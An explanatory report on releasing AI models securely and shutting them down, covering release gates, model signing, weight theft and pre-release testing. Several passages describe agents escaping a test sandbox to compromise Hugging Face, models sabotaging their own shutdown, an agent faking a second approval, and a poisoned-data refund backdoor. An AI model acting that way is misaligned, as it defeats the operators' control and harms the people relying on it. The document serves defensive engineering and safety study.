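# Releasing AI models securely and shutting them down under attack or failure

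## What it means to release a model and to stop one

Releasing an AI model means making it available for use, whether to the developer's own staff, a few chosen customers, the public through an online service, or anyone who downloads the files. Stopping a model means halting all or part of the running system, usually because something has gone wrong. This is popularly called a "kill switch", though no single switch is enough. The two tasks are linked because the form of a release determines who can stop the model later, and how. Software firms faced both tasks well before modern AI, and one of the best-documented failures happened in the stock market.

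### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose orders made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the exchanges with orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. The American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the details in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

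The program, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It ran on eight servers. In the last days of July, Knight's technicians installed new code on a few servers at a time, and one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The eighth server therefore still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. Each order carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had formerly switched Power Peg on, and the new code reused that flag.

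When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others.

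Knight's staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag kept coming in, so Power Peg began running on those servers too.

Knight lacked an ordinary release check. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring someone to double-check the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

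SMARS had no automatic control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering it, or that halted the program when its output became abnormal. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected that limit to the sending of orders. The unwanted positions came to 6.65 billion dollars in 2,700 seconds, or about 2.5 million dollars a second. At that average pace, a cut-off at 2 million would have acted within the first second, and one at 100 million in about 40 seconds. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. Another trading group at Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

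Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and disconnecting it could not cancel trades that had already gone through. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its official Daniel Hawke said brokers should ask, for every component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

### What a release contains

A second technician's review would have served as a release gate, a point in the release process that software may pass only when stated checks have succeeded. A gate for an AI model has to cover more than the model itself. The central part of a release is the weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The release also includes the configuration, which covers the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything a user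 types) and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Safety filters screen requests and answers. If the model will take actions as well as write, the release also includes the software that carries them out.

A change to any of these can alter behaviour while the weights stay the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the AI developer Anthropic's account of complaints about its programming tool in March and April 2026, gives three dated examples. One change lowered the default reasoning effort. Another had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. A third added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Customers who used the same models directly, without the tool, saw no problem. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. The short-answer instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, which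 Anthropic found only when it ran a broader set of tests after release.

In a close parallel to Knight's leftover code, an update on 7 July 2025 to software around Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on the social network X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok had posted antisemitic remarks by then. xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

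Developers also make two products from one model by varying the safeguards and access rules around it. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

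*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats release as a matter of degree, with six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release are enough to discuss stopping a model: internal use, chosen customers, a public service and downloadable weights. Internal use is included because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. Perez recounts that in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an internal security test, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

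### From the model's output to an action

A language model only produces output. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a payment service. It needs both a model and an agent program, which is ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions. Engineers often call this program the "harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that the model commonly does the reasoning, while the harness provides the tools and sets the limits within which that reasoning can lead to action.

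Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its customers, and a customer writes that a parcel never came. The sequence below follows the general pattern in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers that mentions refunds among its examples of tools.

1. The agent program sends the model the customer's message, with a list of available tools that includes one for refunds.
2. The model returns a structured request: the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. No money has moved.
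3. The agent program reads the request and calls the payment service, using the shop's credential (a password, key or token that lets a program use an account).
4. The payment service accepts the instruction and pays the customer.
5. The agent program passes the result back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes a reply to the customer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt about the second step: "The model never runs anything on its own."

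Switching the model off before step 2 prevents the refund. After step 2, the agent program already has the request and the credential, so it can pay out with no model running. After step 4, the money has gone, and recovering it is up to the shop, the payment service and the customer. OpenAI warns programmers that a single response from the model may contain several requests. One response can therefore leave several actions under way. Perez points out that sent messages, placed orders and changed records remain after a halt, wherever in the system it happens.

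The same separation makes it easier to stop the agent. If a model writes text resisting its own shutdown, the text has no effect unless the agent program executes it. The agent program is conventional software, so an operator can revoke its credential, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. The program can also limit the model's choices beforehand. For example, OpenAI advises programmers who already know an order number to supply it from their own code, so that the model can't name the wrong order.

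In practice, the single program in the shop example is often several programs running on several companies' machines. Anthropic runs the code for some tools, including web search, on its own servers, while customers run the code for most others. The points at which an operator can halt such a system, and the order in which to use them, therefore need a separate discussion.

### Stop, rollback, withdrawal and deletion

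People use "stop" and "rollback" loosely, but the difference matters in an emergency. A stop halts a running system, as when xAI disabled Grok. A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. Anthropic rolled back its system prompt on 20 April 2026, four days after adding an instruction to keep answers short. Staff at Knight needed a stop but tried a rollback, which returned them to the dangerous version.

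Withdrawing a released model ends access to it but doesn't necessarily delete it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Because Anthropic still had the weights, it could restore access in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

Deleting a model destroys its weights. Courts and agencies have ordered developers to delete AI models, but deletion is a poor emergency measure because it also destroys material that investigators may need. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights and operating records when the government orders them to stop a model, according to Perez.

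How many of these measures a developer still has depends on the form of the release.

| Form of release | Who runs the model | What the developer can still stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The model, the agent programs and their credentials | Effects already produced outside the company |
| Chosen customers, through a hosted service | The developer | The model, for one customer or for all | Customers' own agent programs and the actions they have started |
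| Public service | The developer | The model for everyone, or for particular accounts | The same, across far more customers |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Its own hosted copy | Every other copy |

In the first three rows, the developer controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer said in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. The number of instances matters even with a hosted service. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, partly because the developer can then update or shut down every instance with minimal disruption.

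In the last row, the developer has given up control for good, since nobody can recall the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, adds that even a repair works only if the people running the copies choose to install it. Each of those people can still stop their own copy, but the developer cannot do it for them.

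### Four adverse conditions

A shutdown that works in normal conditions may fail in an emergency. The most obvious cause is broken equipment or communications. Knight Capital's monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate on the morning the firm most needed them.

Operators may be absent or mistaken. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that people may not press a stop button even when it works and anyone present can use it.

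A hostile person may attack the shutdown mechanism itself. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It targeted the controllers designed to shut the plant down safely.

An AI system may also interfere with its own shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. Perez cautions that such experiments use stylised situations and show only that the behaviour is possible. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%.

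Engineers have long addressed the first two conditions with fail-safe systems, in which loss of power, signal or contact leads to a safe state without a command. In that state, which is defined in advance, the halted system does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. In many chemical plants, for example, losing power or a control signal automatically drives the process towards a safe state, so the stop does not depend on an operator noticing the fault. SMARS, by contrast, kept trading until somebody intervened.

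Fail-safe design gives less protection against an attacker who can alter the safety controllers, as Triton shows. It also depends on choosing the right safe state, which for an agent is seldom just "off". If the shop's agent halts after paying a refund but before recording it, it may pay the same customer again when it restarts.

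## Checking the model's files: integrity, origin and access

Knight Capital lost its money because one of its eight servers held the wrong program and nobody had checked. An AI developer runs the same risk, and the mistake is harder to detect. Engineers can read a program's code, but nobody can tell what a model's weights mean by reading the billions of numbers in the file. Google argued on its security blog that inspecting a model is not enough to show whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it. Developers therefore check where the files came from and whether anyone has changed them since.

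### From hash to verification

A model usually arrives as a folder. Several large files hold the weights, and smaller ones hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model works on. Checking the folder takes five steps.

1. Hash every file. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one.
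2. List the hashes in a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. Sign the manifest. The developer computes a signature from the list with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it.
4. Record the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones.
5. Verify before loading. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files afresh and compares the results with the signed list.

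If a file changes by accident, the chance that its hash stays the same is one in 2^256, or about one in 10^77. An attacker would have to construct a second file with the same hash, and the check is secure only if that is infeasible.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the developer signs a manifest, which lists the model's files, and not the files themselves. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine a genuine tokenizer from one version with genuine weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. One signature over a single package would prevent that, but after a small change to the configuration the developer would have to sign and distribute the whole package again, often tens of gigabytes. With a manifest, the developer replaces the changed file, updates its line in the manifest, and signs the manifest again.

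Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to a widely used signing tool, advises developers to monitor the log for their own identity, because an unexpected entry may mean that someone else is signing in their name. The user's software also checks for proof that the signature is in the log. Logs of this kind arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, in which each hash combines the two below it. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

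Many people handle a model, so checking it once is not enough. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing the model during training and verifying the signature each time somebody uploads the model, puts it into an application or trains another model from it.

### The OpenSSF format and its key options

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised this procedure in June 2025 as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a detached signature, which is kept in a separate file alongside the model so that the weights can be signed without being repackaged. One signature can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. According to Red Hat, the signature file has three layers: a manifest at the centre,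 an envelope that adds the signature, and an outer bundle with whatever the user needs to check it, such as a public key or the log entry.

OMS lets developers choose what kind of key to sign with, and the options differ mainly in how users learn whose key it is. With a company certificate, a certificate authority (the company's own or a public one) confirms that the key belongs to the developer. Developers can also sign their own certificates, though Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. A key without a certificate doesn't identify its owner, so users must get the public key through a channel they already trust.

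Keyless signing, through a free service called Sigstore, uses a key only briefly. The developer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The signing tool signs the manifest with the key, and the log records the event. A user who checks the signature must specify the account and login provider they expect. Google recommends this method as the default because developers have no long-lived key to store, replace or lose.

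NVIDIA has signed every model of its own in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, after training, optimising and packaging it, so the signature covers the files that customers download. The customer fetches the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then checks them with an open-source tool. NVIDIA also suggests checking the tool's hash, since a tampered tool could approve any model. Downloading the certificate from the same site as the model gives little protection if an intruder controls that site, so a copy saved earlier is safer.

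Google tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Kaggle signed each model during upload with the uploader's identity and used access lists to decide who could sign for an organisation. This requires no effort from the uploader, but the signature cannot be used to detect changes made to the model between training and upload.

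### An altered tokenizer and a poisoned dataset

Suppose the shop whose agent handles refunds downloads a new model. An intruder on the download site has altered one entry in the tokenizer file, so that a word in a customer's message reaches the model as a different word. The weights are intact. The shop's software produces this comparison, with invented hashes cut to a few characters:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
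|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e…40 | 7c1e…40 |
| Weights, part 2 | e85a…9b | e85a…9b |
| Configuration | 3b90…e2 | 3b90…e2 |
| Tokenizer | 9f2c…a1 | 41d7…0e |

The last line differs, so the software refuses to load the model. If the intruder had also updated the hash in the manifest, the signature would no longer match it. Signing the new manifest with the intruder's own key would fail too, because the shop has set its software to accept only a specified signer's signature. The shop must also reject unsigned models. In a real demonstration by Red Hat, someone deletes the configuration file from a small IBM model's signed folder, and the tool reports a signature mismatch.

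Suppose instead that the interference came months before the release, when somebody slipped doctored customer conversations into the training data. The model learned from them to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase, and the developer then hashed the files and signed the manifest. When the shop checks the download, every hash matches and the signature is genuine, because these are exactly the files that the developer signed. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) acknowledges a related limit, that a signature is no guarantee against a developer with bad intentions. Finding the hidden phrase requires behavioural tests.

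### What attestations add

An attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what a file was made, or which tests it passed. The usual framework for the first kind is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Under SLSA, the build platform (the system that assembles the software) lists every input in a record called provenance and signs it. Google proposes applying this to AI, treating the training run as the build and the dataset as one of the inputs.

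Provenance could help with the poisoned refund model, depending on when the poisoning happened. If somebody swapped the dataset after the developer reviewed it, the hash in the provenance will differ from the hash of the reviewed data, and the developer can hold the release. If the doctored conversations were in the data from the start, the hashes will match and the comparison won't reveal the poisoning. Once somebody discovers it, the developer can still use the provenance records to find every model that used that dataset, including later models built on the first.

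These checks assume that the training platform hasn't been compromised, since an intruder who controls it can make it sign a false record. Google pointed to existing commercial build services for models that don't need specialised chips, but this doesn't cover large models. It also said that SLSA needed further work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

Attestations also have no effect unless something checks them. In many companies, training records and scan results are kept in separate documents that aren't cryptographically tied to the file, and one team enforces a rule that another skips. A promotion gate puts the checks in one place, at the border of any trusted environment where people train, fine-tune or run models. It first verifies the signed claims and confirms that each one names the file's hash. Otherwise, a test report for last month's version could accompany this month's.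 The gate next enforces a safe loading method and a scan for malicious code, then applies restrictive default settings to the running model. For high-risk files, it can also use warnings from security software that monitors running programs. A company with such a gate can measure what share of incoming files carry checkable claims and how often the gate correctly admits or refuses a file.

### Files that run code when they load

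Some model files are programs, so a gate needs a loading rule and a scan. Python's pickle format stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call arbitrary code. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model produces any output. TensorFlow's SavedModel format carries a similar risk. Safetensors files hold only weights, and GGUF files add descriptive data, but neither format contains executable code. Google advises developers to use Safetensors or GGUF, or to convert existing models before sharing them.

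Many developers have not followed that advice. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a count showing that monthly downloads of pickle-based models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. PyTorch, the software library behind much of this use, has a restricted loading mode that partly addresses the risk. Switching entirely to safetensors would still leave some risk, because some models need custom code in separate files and poisoned weights behave the same in any format.

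Hugging Face runs several scanners on the pickle files it hosts. Most scanners look for dangerous instructions in a file without executing it. *DITTO* (2026) describes a trade-off in existing scanners between covering many files and judging them precisely, and presents a new scanner that follows a file's instructions step by step without executing the risky ones. On the paper's test set, this scanner processed every file, missed no malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones.

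Those are good results, but the scanner's alarms would be less reliable on a public site, where harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose the site holds a million pickle files, of which 100 are malicious. At the same rates, the scanner finds all 100 but also flags about 7,000 harmless files, so only one alarm in 71 is genuine. Somebody has to examine the 70 false alarms for each genuine one, or users will learn to ignore the warnings, as Knight's staff ignored 97 emails. In the test set, where malicious files were much more common, about 14 alarms in 15 were genuine, based on the accuracy score reported in *DITTO*.

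Scanners also fail to finish on some files. *Beyond F1* (2026) therefore rates them on how often they complete a scan and return a verdict, as well as on false alarms. A release gate should reject any file that has no verdict. A clean verdict shows only that the scanner found no dangerous code. The doctored refund model would pass the scan because its fault is in the weights.

### Proving that the version served is the version tested

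Developers often compress a model before serving it by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compression changes the weight files, so the old hashes no longer match and the old test results apply to a different model. Signing the files after optimising them, as NVIDIA does, solves the hash problem. The developer also has to rerun the tests on the compressed files, or at least enough of them to detect a change in behaviour. An attestation can then link the hashes of the original and compressed files, the compression tool and its settings, and the tests that the compressed model passed.

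Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their filters, so their weights have the same hash. A manifest for a hosted service therefore needs entries for the system prompt, the filters, their settings and the agent program. Changing any of these produces a new manifest, which has to go through the gate again. Under that rule, the Claude Code changes of March and April 2026 would each have counted as a new release.

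A manifest can list the right filter even if someone has switched it off for part of the traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran without its blocking filters for dangerous biology on all traffic from the outside contractors who supply human feedback on its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own document, reports that about 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages and answers with the models during this period. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the absence of warnings looked normal. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. An hourly test of each route to the model, using a harmless request that the filter should block, could have revealed the gap on the first day.

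Customers have more difficulty checking the model because they can't see the manifest or the servers. One option is a statistical test, in which an auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. *AEX* (2026) reports that such audits have found many services whose answers deviated from the reference model, and some unofficial resellers that supplied a different model from the one they named. *AEX* proposes that a trusted issuer sign each request together with its answer. The signature establishes who vouches for the answer, but customers must still trust the issuer about which model produced it.

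Hardware can supply stronger evidence. Some processors measure the software they have loaded, in effect by hashing it, and sign the measurement with a key that the software cannot reach. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested this on a gateway, a relay that passes customers' requests to a model provider. Checking the signed measurement took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and setting up the encrypted session took about 4 more. Both steps happen only once per session, so the delay is no obstacle. However, the proof covers only the gateway, and the customer still relies on the provider to say which model answered. To prove that too, the provider would have to run the model itself on hardware of this kind and publish the measurement that customers should expect.

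### Who can reach the weights

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use the model as if it had been released for download. The thief can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot shut that copy down. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that the thief needs little more than the computing power to run the model. It grades protection in five security levels (SL), according to the attackers each level can probably defeat.

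| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with encryption keys in a managed store |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, and software interfaces that make copying difficult |
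| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of SL5's requirements, such as new buildings and special hardware, take years to plan. In December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. That rating fits Anthropic's admission in August that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques, and that no leading developer could keep them out.

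Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights. RAND estimates that leading models are terabytes in size. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but 18.5 days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, which gives staff a fair chance to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them very effective and cheap, while others expected them to hamper legitimate work and achieve little. The calculation supports the first group where machines normally send out text, which is tiny compared with the weights, but a research cluster that moves large files all day is harder to cap.

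The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few tens of staff, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through a narrow interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An Anthropic spokesman said the effort had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report.

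Access to a model's service is less useful to an attacker than access to its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

Separation of duties means that no one can carry out a dangerous operation alone. In a release, the engineer who trains the model should not also approve its test results and sign its files. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights. Such a rule works only if the approvals come from two different people. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Approvals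 should therefore come from named staff, each with a hardware security key that no agent can operate.

### When somebody steals a signing key

A thief with the developer's signing key can alter a model and sign it, and the altered model will pass every check described so far. The best protection is to make the key hard to copy. Sigstore's tool can use a key stored in a hardware device, which signs on request without releasing the key. An intruder could still send requests to the device, so using it also needs a second person's approval.

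If the key does get out, the developer has to act in roughly this order:

1. Halt all signing and releases, and tell users to stop trusting the key. With a certificate, the issuing authority can revoke it. A bare key has no authority behind it, so the developer must reach every user directly.
2. Find what the thief signed. If the log shows 41 signatures and the developer's records show 40 releases, the extra entry leads to the false model.
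3. Block that model by its hash, and stop any system that has already loaded it.
4. Compare the genuine models with a manifest kept offline, sign them again with a new key and distribute the new public key.

Step 2 is much easier with a log, because its timestamps separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it. Sigstore's keyless method logs each signature automatically, but signing with a key alone creates no public record. A thief can then backdate what they sign, so the developer has to treat every signature from that key as suspect, including those on legitimate releases from before the theft.

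Keyless signing reduces the danger of a stolen key because the certificate soon expires, but it gives attackers a reason to target the login account instead. An intruder who takes over that account can sign as the developer until someone notices the entries in the log. The developer then has to recover the account, end its open sessions and publish the time from which users should reject signatures made through it.

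Developers should rehearse replacing every key at once, because keys could become unsafe even if nobody steals them. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. It did not say which methods were affected. Sigstore's tool accepts only elliptic-curve keys when it uses a hardware device. If elliptic-curve cryptography proved weak, an attacker could forge signatures without stealing the key, however well the device protected it.

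## Testing what the model does and deciding whether to release it

The shop's refund model can have a valid signature even though a certain phrase makes it approve any refund. A developer has to run a model on many tasks and examine the results to find out how it behaves. The larger companies publish these results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September 2026, covers most of the checks that a release gate needs.

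### Dangerous capabilities

Testers first examine how the model could help someone who wants to cause harm. They set it problems in biology, chemistry, computer security and AI research, then compare its results with those of human experts and earlier models. For some tests they use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1. The model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

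*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2 that show how hard such judgements are. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but asked what score would have met the threshold. The objection is fair, because a developer can explain away any result unless it writes down, before the test, the score that would block release.

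Crossing a threshold rarely blocks a release by itself. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5.5 at CB-1 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A release gate should block a model that has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are missing or too weak.

### Strength of the safeguards

Testers check whether the safeguards are too weak by attacking the product as customers will receive it, with its filters on. They send harmful requests, some in a single message and others spread over a long conversation, and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting answers that the safeguards should block. They also plant instructions in web pages and documents that an agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. They record how many attacks succeed, how much dangerous help each one yields, and how many harmless requests the filters block.

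Averages matter less in jailbreak testing than in other tests, because an attacker who finds one working method can repeat it and share it. One severe jailbreak should therefore block release, even after thousands of failed attempts. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, and said the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as its predecessor, Opus 5. The company also made its filters temporarily more cautious, so they block some harmless requests while it works on their accuracy, and customers notice. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing two months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust.

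Testers should also try the model with its outer filters off, to learn how much protection they provide. When tested as an agent without these filters, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A filter outage, like the one that affected Anthropic's contractors for nearly a year, would matter more for such a model.

### Unwanted behaviour in long agent tasks

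An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. To test for this, developers give it long tasks with real tools, clear limits and some obstacle, such as a missing permission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents among recent additions to the company's tests. Testers then read the whole record of each run, because an agent can break a rule and still give a correct final answer. Anthropic's alignment researchers recommend counting concrete acts, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript.

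One of Anthropic's tests puts the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep it from reaching anything outside. The model faces more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it can solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share in which each version used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
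| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% is large, but the gap between the last two models is only about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be due to chance.

Test runs must be as long as real ones. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at random in one step out of 10,000. A 20-step test has a 0.2% chance of catching a breach, but the chance of at least one breach in a 5,000-step working session is 39%. A developer can set a maximum rate for minor breaches and refuse to release a model after a single serious one, such as the model switching off its own monitoring.

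### Hidden triggers

The doctored refund model would pass all these tests unless a tester happened to type the trigger phrase. Testers look for triggers by sending pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as a date, a name or an unusual string of words, and checking whether the model's decision changes when it shouldn't. Any repeatable change that the developer can't explain should block release.

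Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by guessing alone. If it is five words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 3.2 × 10^21 possibilities, and testing a million a second would take about 100 million years. Testers therefore need clues. They can search the training data for phrases that appear unusually often alongside approved refunds, or use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity, to look for unusual patterns when it makes a decision.

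Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It treats unwanted behaviour that appears only in certain contexts as a separate problem, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. No behavioural test can rule out unwanted behaviour set off by a well-chosen trigger. The shop can limit the damage by having its agent program refuse any refund larger than the original payment, whatever the model outputs.

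### Regressions against the previous version

The last check is to run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same settings. An overall score can hide a decline in one area. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse. Opus 5.5 also gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal substances. Anthropic judged the two models' performance broadly comparable and released Opus 5.5.

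Whether a drop should block release depends on its size and on what the model will be used for. The developer needs enough trials to tell a real drop from chance. If the old model answers 98% of 1,000 requests safely and the new one 97%, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 percentage points, so the one-point drop could easily be chance. With 10,000 requests for each model, the standard error is 0.2 points and the same drop is almost certainly real. The developer should set the largest acceptable drop for each category in advance, and rerun the comparison whenever the system prompt or filters change.

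### What a clean test proves

A test without a single failure still leaves room for many failures in use. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of tasks. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

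After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers use the model ten million times a day, that bound still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show it. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure.

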